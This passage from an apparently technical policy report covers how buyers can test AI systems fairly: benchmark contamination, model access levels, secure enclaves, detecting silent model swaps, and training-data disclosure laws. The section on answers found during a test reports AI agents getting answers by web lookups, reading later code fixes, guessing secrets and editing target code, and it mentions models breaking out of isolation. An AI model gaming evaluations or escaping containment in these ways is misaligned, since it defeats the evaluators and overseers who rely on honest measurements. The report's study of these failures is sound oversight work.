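Paul Romer, an economist and Nobel laureate, objected that the planned holdout was not independent enough. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued for testing o3 on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. He had a point, since a company with good mathematicians and the problem statements can work out many of the answers itself.

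When Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI's higher figure came from a different version of the model with more computing time, on a somewhat different set of problems, so the lower score is not evidence of contamination. For a buyer, though, the effect is much the same as contamination, because the announced score was not for the product on sale.

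### Scores on the problems OpenAI could see

OpenAI later commissioned a harder set called Tier 4, and Epoch AI held back a larger share of it than of the original set, Tiers 1–3. By March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and neither for the other 20. In Tiers 1–3, it had all 290 private problem statements and 237 of the solutions.

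If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI held. The table gives the results for three of the models. The figures for the first two come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held the solutions back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (solved in at least one of two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
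| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting." That describes the result fairly, but the comparison could easily have missed over-fitting. The held-out problems may be easier, which would hide any advantage the models had on the problems OpenAI had seen. A random split would have made the two groups comparable on average. Results from a rival's model, whose developer had seen neither group, would help show how much the groups differ in difficulty.

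The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern, with scores 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI held. Epoch AI found this difference was not statistically significant. The smaller group has only 53 problems, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 points in favor of the held-out problems to 25 points in favor of the others. The data are therefore compatible with no contamination or with enough contamination to mislead a buyer badly.

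### What ownership does to independence

Epoch AI wrote the test, ran it and published the scores, so in one sense it was independent. But without anyone having to cheat, the company under test could study material that its competitors couldn't, decide whether a second evaluator could have the problems, and for a time decide whether the public could know who had paid.

Suppose the vendor of the appeals system paid the evaluator to write the 1,000 test appeals on the same terms. The vendor would own the appeals and could read most of the rulings. If the agency doubted the result, it would need the vendor's permission to have another evaluator repeat the test. A rival bidder could reasonably complain that it was taking a test its competitor had already read.

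Who pays for a test matters less than who owns the items, who can see them and who controls what the evaluator says about the arrangement. A vendor can pay without having any of these rights. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states the funding on the benchmark's page, but OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the set.

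FrontierMath has also contained errors, another problem that private tests are prone to. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI released a new version in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, because few outsiders could check the answers. An agency with a secret test should have a second group of experts check its rulings before it fails a vendor over two or three points.

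The best score on the corrected Tier 4 is now 100%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page. A test that the best models answer perfectly can still show that a weaker model fails, but it can't rank the strongest ones, however well its owner kept it secret.

### Medical devices that change after approval

Makers of medical AI often hold the test data themselves, and they may want to use the same data again for each new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been dealing with this for longer than most AI buyers. Its guidance on software that helps radiologists find abnormalities in scans, first issued in 2012, discourages repeated use of test data. If a manufacturer does plan to reuse its data, the FDA recommends that it:

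- draw the test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time
- retire cases from scanning methods that are no longer current
- set a small, fixed limit on how many times it uses each case
- keep the cases away from everyone outside the assessment team, especially the developers, and release only summary results
- log every use of the data, including who had access, the test conditions and the results.

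Drawing each test at random from a larger pool reduces how much tuning to one test raises a vendor's score on the next. If the appeals agency kept 5,000 appeals and drew 1,000 for each test, any two tests would share about 200. If the vendor had tuned its model to the first test and gained 3 points there, it would keep that gain on only a fifth of the second test's items, which would add 0.6 points to its score.

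The protection weakens with each test if the collection stays the same size. In the fifth test, about 59% of the appeals would have appeared in at least one earlier test. The agency would need to add new appeals and retire the most used ones, as the FDA suggests.

Since late 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will retrain and test the software, and what results each new version must achieve. It can then release versions that follow the plan without applying again, but it should not release a version that fails its tests. In its final December 2024 guidance on these plans for AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they will keep test data separate from training data.

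This is a sensible model for a vendor that retrains often, because the parties agree on the test before anyone knows how the new version will perform. But FDA guidance is advisory, and the manufacturer usually runs the test on data it holds, so developers and testers are separated only within one company. An acquirer that can't inspect that company's access log has to trust it, just as it would if a vendor ran the acceptance test.

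### Public tests and their private counterparts

The most direct way to check whether a public test is still reliable is to write a new one like it. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. They had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from AI, and tried to match the originals in difficulty, number of solution steps and size of the answers.

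The 13% drop mentioned earlier comes from the first version of their study, but a revised version put the largest drop at 8 points. Some families of models did worse on the new problems at nearly every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the old test's wording tended to have larger drops. This relationship was loose, but it suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

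The strongest models' results could mean that their developers had kept the test out of training, or that the models were good enough to solve either set without having memorized anything. The researchers couldn't tell which because they didn't have the training data.

Rewording old questions is cheaper than writing new ones, but it creates its own problems. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original wording and 54.5% on versions that described the main subject indirectly instead of naming it. On law questions, accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points, which would worry the appeals agency.

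There are good reasons to doubt that contamination caused all of this. An indirect description can make a question harder for anyone, and there were only about 17 law questions. GPT-4o, one of the tested models, wrote the reworded versions, and its score rose by 9 points on the simpler paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, close to guessing, which looks more like a failure to read its answers correctly than a lack of knowledge. The models are also old now.

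The best-known withdrawal of 2026 involved SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks in which a model fixes real past bugs in open-source software. OpenAI published this version of the benchmark in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

The benchmark had faulty tests as well as contamination. Its top score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It audited 27.6% of the tasks, concentrating on those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%.

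The two faults can make each other worse. Suppose a task's automatic check requires a function name that appears in the original fix but not in the instructions. A capable programmer who has never seen the fix will probably fail. A model that trained on the published fix may reproduce the name and pass. Such tasks would favor contaminated models over clean ones, so correcting the checks also helps defend against contamination.

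SWE-bench Pro includes a private set of tasks from companies' own code. When Scale AI released it in September 2025, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Contamination would produce gaps like these, but the private tasks also come from different software, which may be harder to work on. After a detailed audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

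These comparisons give an acquirer good reason to distrust a vendor's score on any well-known public test, but the acquirer can't reliably use them to estimate how much contamination inflated that score. Differences in difficulty and errors in the tests' answers also contribute to the gap between public and private scores, and their effect can easily be as large as that of contamination.

### Answers found during a test

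A private test can also fail while it is running if the model finds the answers itself. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for this in records of its past tests of AI agents (models that use tools over many steps). It had another AI model search the records for signs of cheating, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. The rates were low, as described earlier, but the individual cases show how the models got the answers.

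In one set of hacking challenges, a model has to break into a system and find a secret string. CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 solving a challenge by looking up a solution online, and one of the older model o3 doing so. No other model in the comparison had succeeded this way. In a separate case, agents found an answer string accidentally left in a configuration file, which cutting off internet access would not have prevented.

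CAISI left the internet connected during SWE-bench Verified because the models needed to install software packages. o3 used the connection to read newer versions of the programs it was supposed to repair, and found the fix there. This happened in only two of 498 tasks, but it would have been hard to prevent without changing the test. An appeals system that needs to look up current law poses the same problem, but the evaluator could give it a fixed copy of the legal database with the test rulings removed.

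Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model CAISI checked tried at least once to guess a secret string without solving the challenge, and several edited their local copy of the target's code to make it easier to attack. Hamin and Edelman call the rates of successful cheating lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. The records are also from 2025 and earlier, and the models that found answers online were among the more capable at the time.

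Whether a lookup counts as cheating depends on the rules. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, Epoch AI found that it had apparently used a shortcut from a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about. A mathematician would be praised for finding that paper, but the author meant the problem to require much more original work, so the score did not measure what the author intended.

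The usual remedy is to cut off the network, but isolation can fail. It did in the July 2026 breakout mentioned earlier, when models under test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What published test reports leave out

Angulo and colleagues checked how much a buyer could learn about these problems from the documents that developers and evaluators publish with their scores. They collected 41 documents, of which 21 came from just seven organizations and 20 were papers about evaluations. Two outside readers used a fixed manual to judge whether each document described its controls for the five routes of contamination, looking only at the first capability score in each.

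After dropping three documents, Angulo and colleagues found that none of the rest addressed all five routes. The table shows how many documents fully described their controls for each route, and how many at least mentioned them. The last column gives kappa, a measure of how well the two readers agreed in the main part of the study. Kappa is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

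| Route | Fully described | At least mentioned | Agreement (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 5% | 21% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Acquired during the test | 5% | 38% | 0.24 |

The two zeros make the readers' agreement look worse than it was. The readers gave derivative contamination the same rating in 79% of documents, but almost every rating was "absent," so they would often agree by chance. For the same reason, the study doesn't show whether readers would agree about a document that did describe such controls.

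The disagreement over acquired answers is more serious. The readers agreed only 55% of the time, and ten of the 18 disagreements that remained after a clarification were about whether the question applied to the test. One reader might think a model with no web access had no way to find answers, while the other remembered that it could open files. The 5% in that row is one of the 21 documents in which the model had some way to acquire answers.

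Developers' own reports on new models were the easiest to rate and disclosed the least, perhaps because each report covers dozens of tests in limited space. A missing description doesn't prove that the evaluator took no precautions. Two careful readers with a manual often couldn't agree on what a document said about contamination, although one pair is a small sample. A contract that only requires a vendor to "disclose its contamination controls" could lead to the same disagreement between lawyers. The agency would do better to ask a separate question about each route to contamination, such as whether the model could open files or reach a network during the test, and to accept "unknown" as an answer if the vendor explains why.

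## Getting access to the weights and proving which model was tested

The evaluator needs access to the model to check the vendor's answers about contamination. The kind of access determines which questions the evaluator can answer and who else sees the test.

### What each level of access can answer

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access also provides some internals, such as token probabilities, or lets the evaluator fine-tune the model. White-box access covers all the internals, sometimes through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. The table adapts these levels to an acceptance test.

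| Access | What the evaluator can find out | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted outputs | Whether the system meets the accuracy standard, and how it handles reworded items | Which model answered, and whether the host kept the items |
| Outputs with token probabilities | How confident the model is, whether it has changed, and some signs of contamination | Whether the host kept the items |
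| Fine-tuning | What the model can do after further training, including abilities it normally hides | Whether the delivered version will use those abilities |
| Internal activations | Some behavior that the outputs don't reveal | Whether the model trained on the test, since current probes can't tell |
| Full weights | All of the above, without showing anyone the test | What the model trained on, and whether the vendor will deliver the same weights |

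Token probabilities can make an accuracy test more precise. Suppose the appeals model picks its rulings partly at random and gives the right ruling on appeal i with probability pᵢ. If the evaluator marks one answer per appeal, the variance of the score is

(1/n) × [variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

The second term comes from the random choice of answer, and it disappears if the evaluator averages the probabilities instead. If pᵢ is 0.9 for three-quarters of the appeals and 0.1 for the rest, true accuracy is 70%. On 1,000 appeals, averaging then reduces the standard error from 1.4 to 1.1 points and the model's chance of reaching 72% by luck from 9% to about 3%.

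Many hosts don't offer these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 23% of the working endpoints (addresses where a host serves a particular model) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts' models, returned them. Those endpoints gave probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each point in the reply. The ordering test and similar contamination checks need probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, so an agency has to ask for access beyond the standard interface.

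Fine-tuning a model and examining its activations are most useful for finding hidden abilities. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which methods using a model's internals uncovered dangerous capabilities that its outputs had not revealed. An agency buying an appeals system usually doesn't need to do this, and would want the weights mainly to keep the test away from the vendor.

### Ways to protect both secrets

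If the weights are public, the evaluator can download them, so protecting the test no longer conflicts with protecting the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading commercial model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

The cheapest compromise leaves the model with the host and forbids the host to keep the test items. The host can back its promise with a log of who connected to the test server and what they opened, which an outside auditor can check. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that no-logging terms have long kept outside tests confidential. But Trask and colleagues warn that items could still slip into training by accident. An auditor can confirm that the log shows no copying, but not that it covers every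 way the items could be copied. The agency could also put random file numbers in the test items and check later models for them.

If the vendor installs the model on the acquirer's own servers, the test never has to leave them. The vendor then relies on the acquirer to keep the weights secure for as long as they stay there. The acquirer may also have to buy equipment just for testing.

A supervised clean room shortens the exposure. The vendor loads the weights onto an isolated machine at a neutral site, the evaluator loads the test, and guards make sure nobody connects anything else. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use on-site review rooms, escorts and staff screening. The vendor's observer should watch the doors and cables but not the screen. Both sides will want the disk destroyed afterward, but they should first record which model was on it.

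In escrow, a neutral party holds a copy of the weights under agreed conditions. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, includes a version in which a trusted third party receives both the model and the test and runs them unencrypted. A careless custodian could then leak both the model and the test. However, escrow gives the agency a preserved copy of the tested model, which it would otherwise lose when the vendor moves to a newer model. There appears to be no published trial of escrow or a physical clean room for a leading commercial model.

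### Sealed weights and a sealed test

Secure hardware can take over part of the custodian's job. A secure enclave is a protected computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also contains a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign an attestation, a statement identifying the software that is running.

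In the method that Trask and colleagues describe, a test works like this:

1. One party rents an enclave and starts it with software that both can inspect. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party checks the attestation against the software it expects. Anyone can rebuild most of that software from public source code to confirm the match.
3. The model's owner sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test.
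4. Both approve the code. Either can hide parts of its own code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends summary scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

The team tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model from Google DeepMind. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used private prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. An earlier trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. That trial tested GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset.

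The parties still have to trust the chip makers and the software. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the secrecy would require collusion between the cloud company and the hardware manufacturer. But in their pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chips to keep out a company that had physical control of them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues acknowledge in *Attestable Audits* (2025) that researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. An agency can reduce this risk by renting the enclave from a company with no connection to the vendor.

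An evaluator that receives only summary scores also can't read the model's individual responses, so it may miss a scoring error or a model that looked up the correct answers during the test. The parties could let the evaluator see the responses to a random sample of items.

The cost depends heavily on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model in an enclave on an ordinary processor. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs large models. For 1,000 appeals of 5,000 tokens each, the cost would be $290 instead of $6. The delay is a bigger problem, because at 1.84 tokens per second one machine would need 31 days, longer than the 30-day overlap in GSA's clause. The GPU would need about seven hours.

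Enclaves that include a GPU are much faster. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran an 8-billion-weight model on a single Nvidia H100. Secure mode cut tokens per second by 15% when the model handled one request at a time, and by 3% when it handled 64 at once. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 paper, not their pilot. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that a larger model could reach its capacity with fewer simultaneous requests in secure mode than in normal mode.

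In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues reported that secure mode did not work across several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. That limit no longer applies. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) benchmarked seven production models on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. These provide about 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold a model with 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes. The study assumes the hardware is secure. Models that have to run across several machines remain harder to protect.

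### Matching the tested model to the delivered one

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one weight produces a different string. An evaluator that has the weights can compute the hash during the test, and the agency can compute it again on delivery. If the two match, the files are almost certainly identical. A mismatch could have many causes, from a new file format to a new model.

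A hash is much weaker evidence with hosted access, because the host can report the right hash while running another model. Attestation can close this gap. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, an enclave signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the test items to the score. When the system goes into service, a second enclave loads a model only if its hash matches. Each answer then comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model.

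Vendors often quantize a model before deploying it, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the hash. Schnabl's team handles this by quantizing the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the smaller version came from the original. But the two versions may differ in accuracy. In the team's trial, the 4-bit model answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although other settings caused some of that gap. The evaluator should test the version that the agency will use.

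Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the special hardware. They show mathematically that a computation was correct while revealing nothing about the weights, but at present they are far too slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that one system takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, one-word rulings on 1,000 appeals would take a month.

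### Detecting a silent swap

If the host provides neither weights nor attestations, the evaluator has to use the model's outputs to check which model was tested. A host might substitute a cheaper model, or send requests to a different version when its servers are busy.

Unannounced changes appear to be common. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in total and flagged 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Almost all involved models with public weights, and none involved the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The team asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes, and none gave details.

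Unofficial resellers are much riskier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing how they get it. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed a check of which model was answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through the resellers. An authorized reseller with a government contract is probably far more reliable, but its customers can't see which model answers them either.

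It is fairly easy to detect when a host has substituted a very different model, but harder when the substitute is a slightly altered version of the original. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which software that reads only the text told different models apart about 98% of the time. When they tried the same approach on four models and their 8-bit versions, it did no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family, and a hidden instruction could change the answer. Comparing the statistics of many outputs worked better for larger models, but a host could defeat that test by sending only a fifth of requests to the substitute.

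Small swaps can still matter. In the same study, the 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B lost only half a point on MMLU but about five points on a mathematics test. An agency can't assume that a substitute that does well on a public benchmark will do as well on appeals.

Checking for identical answers doesn't work as proof of which model was tested, even with random sampling turned off. Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total, and that order can depend on what else the server is doing. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different outputs.

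Their own method allows for this by using a trusted copy of the model. The host and the verifier share the random seed that determines how the model picks its tokens. The verifier runs the host's answer through the trusted copy and checks whether that copy would have picked the same tokens. Over 98% of tokens match when the host is honest, and the method identified 4-bit versions almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Small changes are harder to detect if the two sides use different GPUs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes another comparison with a trusted copy, which can detect quantization, fine-tuning and full replacement. An escrow agent that holds the tested weights could run checks like these on a sample of the agency's real cases.

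Without a trusted copy, the evaluator can record the model's behavior on the day of the test and look for changes later. Chauvin and colleagues do this by repeatedly sending the single letter "x" and comparing the average probabilities for the first token of the reply. Their method can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at one commercial model's prices. Light training of an adapter was harder to detect with every method they tried, because it changes the model much less. This limits the method's use for the appeals agency, whose vendor may well fine-tune with an adapter.

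A later method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the likeliest reply, so that the model gives each about half the time. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The evaluator collects n replies on the day of the test and n more later, and flags a change if a token appears in one set but not the other. If the tie is exact and nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

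4 / 2ⁿ,

which is about 1 in 260,000 for 20 replies. Real ties are less tidy, and a cheaper version using three replies to each of five prompts had an AUROC of 0.9. Over 23 days, the team found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One host's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight model to an entirely different one with 14 billion.

These methods have two limits in a contract dispute. A host that recognizes the monitoring prompts can answer them with the original model, so the evaluator should keep its prompts secret and vary them. An alarm also doesn't prove a breach, because it doesn't show what changed and new hardware can set one off. It is still a good reason to repeat the acceptance test.

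### Changes that leave the weights alone

Even with identical weights, the delivered system may behave differently from the one the evaluator tested. For example, the host may use a different system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to every request. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the version of the Grok chatbot on the social network X had three incidents involving altered system prompts in 2025. Its developer blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

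The appeals system could change in other ways too. A new safety filter might block files that describe injuries, or the vendor might add the tribunal's latest rulings to the search index. A router, which picks the model for each request, might start sending short appeals to a cheaper one. Such changes can also be accidental. In 2025, Anthropic had infrastructure bugs that went unnoticed for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

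The one-letter probe should usually detect a new system prompt, but it won't trigger a filter for medical evidence or a search of the legal database. Attestation can cover more of the system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes a list of approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Outsiders can check this list against the attestation. An agency could ask for the list to include filters, routing rules and sampling settings too. A legal database has to keep changing, so it is more practical to record which version the system used for each ruling.

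### Theft, trade secrets and cost

Vendors worry most about theft of the weights, and Bucknall and colleagues note growing concern that stolen weights could also threaten national security. The risk of theft is a strong objection to sending the weights to every customer's evaluator, but a much weaker one to using a secure enclave or an interface that provides token probabilities while the weights stay with the developer.

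Even limited access can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and several large hosts restricted their interfaces in response, as Cai and colleagues report. An evaluator who works for several developers might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and limiting access to what the test requires. These precautions seem adequate for an acceptance test, where the evaluator needs a few thousand answers and has no reason to explore the model's design.

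The objection about staff time is stronger for a small vendor, which may have nobody who has set up an enclave. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard procedures and a single liaison, which would reduce negotiation but not the technical work. The agency can offer to pay for the enclave and reuse the same setup for later versions of the model.

### What outside evaluators have obtained

Outside evaluators have recently gained more access to some models, including the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. But they often still have very little time. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

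Government access expanded in 2026, but it was voluntary and depended on politics. The British institute was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess the safety of Claude Mythos, according to CEPA, a think tank. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August. The White House had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

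That month the White House asked for a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. By October 11 the administration had reportedly dropped its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

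US agencies that buy AI can get help with testing methods. CAISI has worked with GSA on tests that agencies can run before and after they deploy a system, and NIST is developing evaluation methods with OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the software in the Gemini pilot, according to ExecutiveGov. But neither project gives an agency a right to test a particular vendor's model. An agency with a 30-day testing window needs its access written into the contract, because even a national institute can lose early access for a few weeks over a political request.

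## Records of what a model was trained on

Even full access to the weights doesn't show what a model was trained on. To find out whether 120 of its appeals leaked, the agency needs a provenance record, which lists the training data, its versions, and its sources. Developers disclose more about their training data than they did a year ago, mainly because the European Union and California now require it. But no current disclosure rule would reveal whether the training data included those 120 appeals.

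### What the record has to contain

| Entry | What it would tell the appeals agency |
| --- | --- |
| Sources | Whether the vendor collected the tribunal's website or reused old support tickets |
| Collection dates | Whether the data could include the test items, or rulings that settled them |
| Dataset versions | Exactly which files to search, with a hash for each |
| Filters | Whether the vendor removed known test items, and how it looked for them |
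| Synthetic data | Which model wrote it, since that model may have trained on the test |
| Fine-tuning and feedback data | Whether the agency's own inputs went into later training |
| Parent model | Whose weights the vendor started from, and who holds the records for them |

Vendors can easily overlook feedback data because it may not look like a dataset. Suppose a vendor pays reviewers to correct the model's answers to a sample of logged requests, then trains on the corrections. If the agency ran its test through hosted access, that sample could include test appeals, and the model would then be trained on them with expert answers.

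The record also has to identify the weights the training produced, preferably by their hash. Otherwise a vendor could hand over an accurate record for the wrong version of the model.

Evidence about training data can come from a vendor's statement, an outsider's search or a cryptographic proof. A statement can cover everything in the table, but its reliability depends on the vendor's honesty and record-keeping. A search can find test items that the vendor didn't know it had, but only in the files the vendor supplies. A proof can link particular files to the finished weights, but it doesn't show what the files contain. An agency with both a search and a proof would know that its appeals are absent from the files and that those files produced the model. Current laws and guidance call only for statements.

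### Datasheets and bills of materials

In a datasheet, the people who assembled a dataset explain what it contains and how they collected it. A model card gives similar information about a model. Both are voluntary in most settings, and many developers skip them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of models had a model card. In the US, MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that advises the government, recommended that agencies require data cards, a short form of datasheet, but OMB's current memorandum only encourages documentation in general.

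An AI bill of materials is a structured list of a system's models, datasets and software, based on the lists that software companies use to track security flaws. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on what one should include. Its roughly 50 fields come closest to what an evaluator needs, and include a hash of each dataset, where the data came from, how it was cleaned, how any synthetic data was generated, and which models the developer fine-tuned or distilled. The guidance has no separate field for collection dates, and all of its fields are voluntary.

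A dataset hash can confirm that a file the vendor produces later is the original one, but it does not reveal what the file contains.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, criticize the G7 list for including open-ended fields, such as "security controls," that companies will fill in differently. They also expect the developers of the most widely used commercial models to withhold the origin and lineage of their data as trade secrets. They recommend keeping those fields and marking the gaps as "known unknowns." This label helps a buyer because a blank field could mean either that there was no parent model or that nobody asked.

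### The European and Californian laws

The EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. Providers describe their public, private, crawled, user and synthetic data, but the law asks for a broad summary rather than a technically detailed one. For crawled data, providers list only the top 10% of domains by amount of content, which could easily leave out a tribunal's website. Maynard, who compiles the summaries into a dataset, notes that they give dataset sizes only in coarse bands.

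The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty on August 2, 2026. But the Act's fuller documentation rules for high-risk systems, which would cover the appeals model, are not yet in force. The EU has postponed rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the data, when the developer collected and first used it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must publish a new summary if retraining materially changes how the system works or performs. The law covers systems available to the public, so a model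 fine-tuned for one agency may fall outside it, and it exempts defense systems made only for a federal entity. OpenAI's disclosure describes broad groups of data across all its systems, so it is little help to an evaluator checking one version.

| What an evaluator needs | G7 bill of materials | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Yes | By category, with the largest crawled domains | High-level |
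| Collection dates | No separate field | Period for crawled data | Yes |
| Exact versions | Hash of each dataset | No | No |
| Filters | Curation steps | Copyright opt-outs and illegal content | Whether and why the developer processed the data |
| Synthetic data | Method used | Models that generated it | Only whether the developer used it |
| Parent model | Yes | Depends on the parent's own summary | Not among the topics |
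| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary | Enforceable since August | In force during a court challenge |

### How complete the disclosures are

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues looked for EU summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers, and a similar document from Microsoft that may not have been meant as one. They graded all five on up to 242 questions. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus scored 93% on transparency, and Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33%.

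A high grade doesn't mean an evaluator could trace a test item. The image company Bria scored 87% for a model trained only on licensed data, and the template has relatively few questions about licensed data. The graders also couldn't check whether a summary was true, since they had only the documents.

The summaries were weak on parent models, the earlier models from which others are built. The Polish model Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and the team couldn't find a summary from Mistral. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 gave no details of the earlier model it came from. Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure what the law requires in that case and didn't deduct points.

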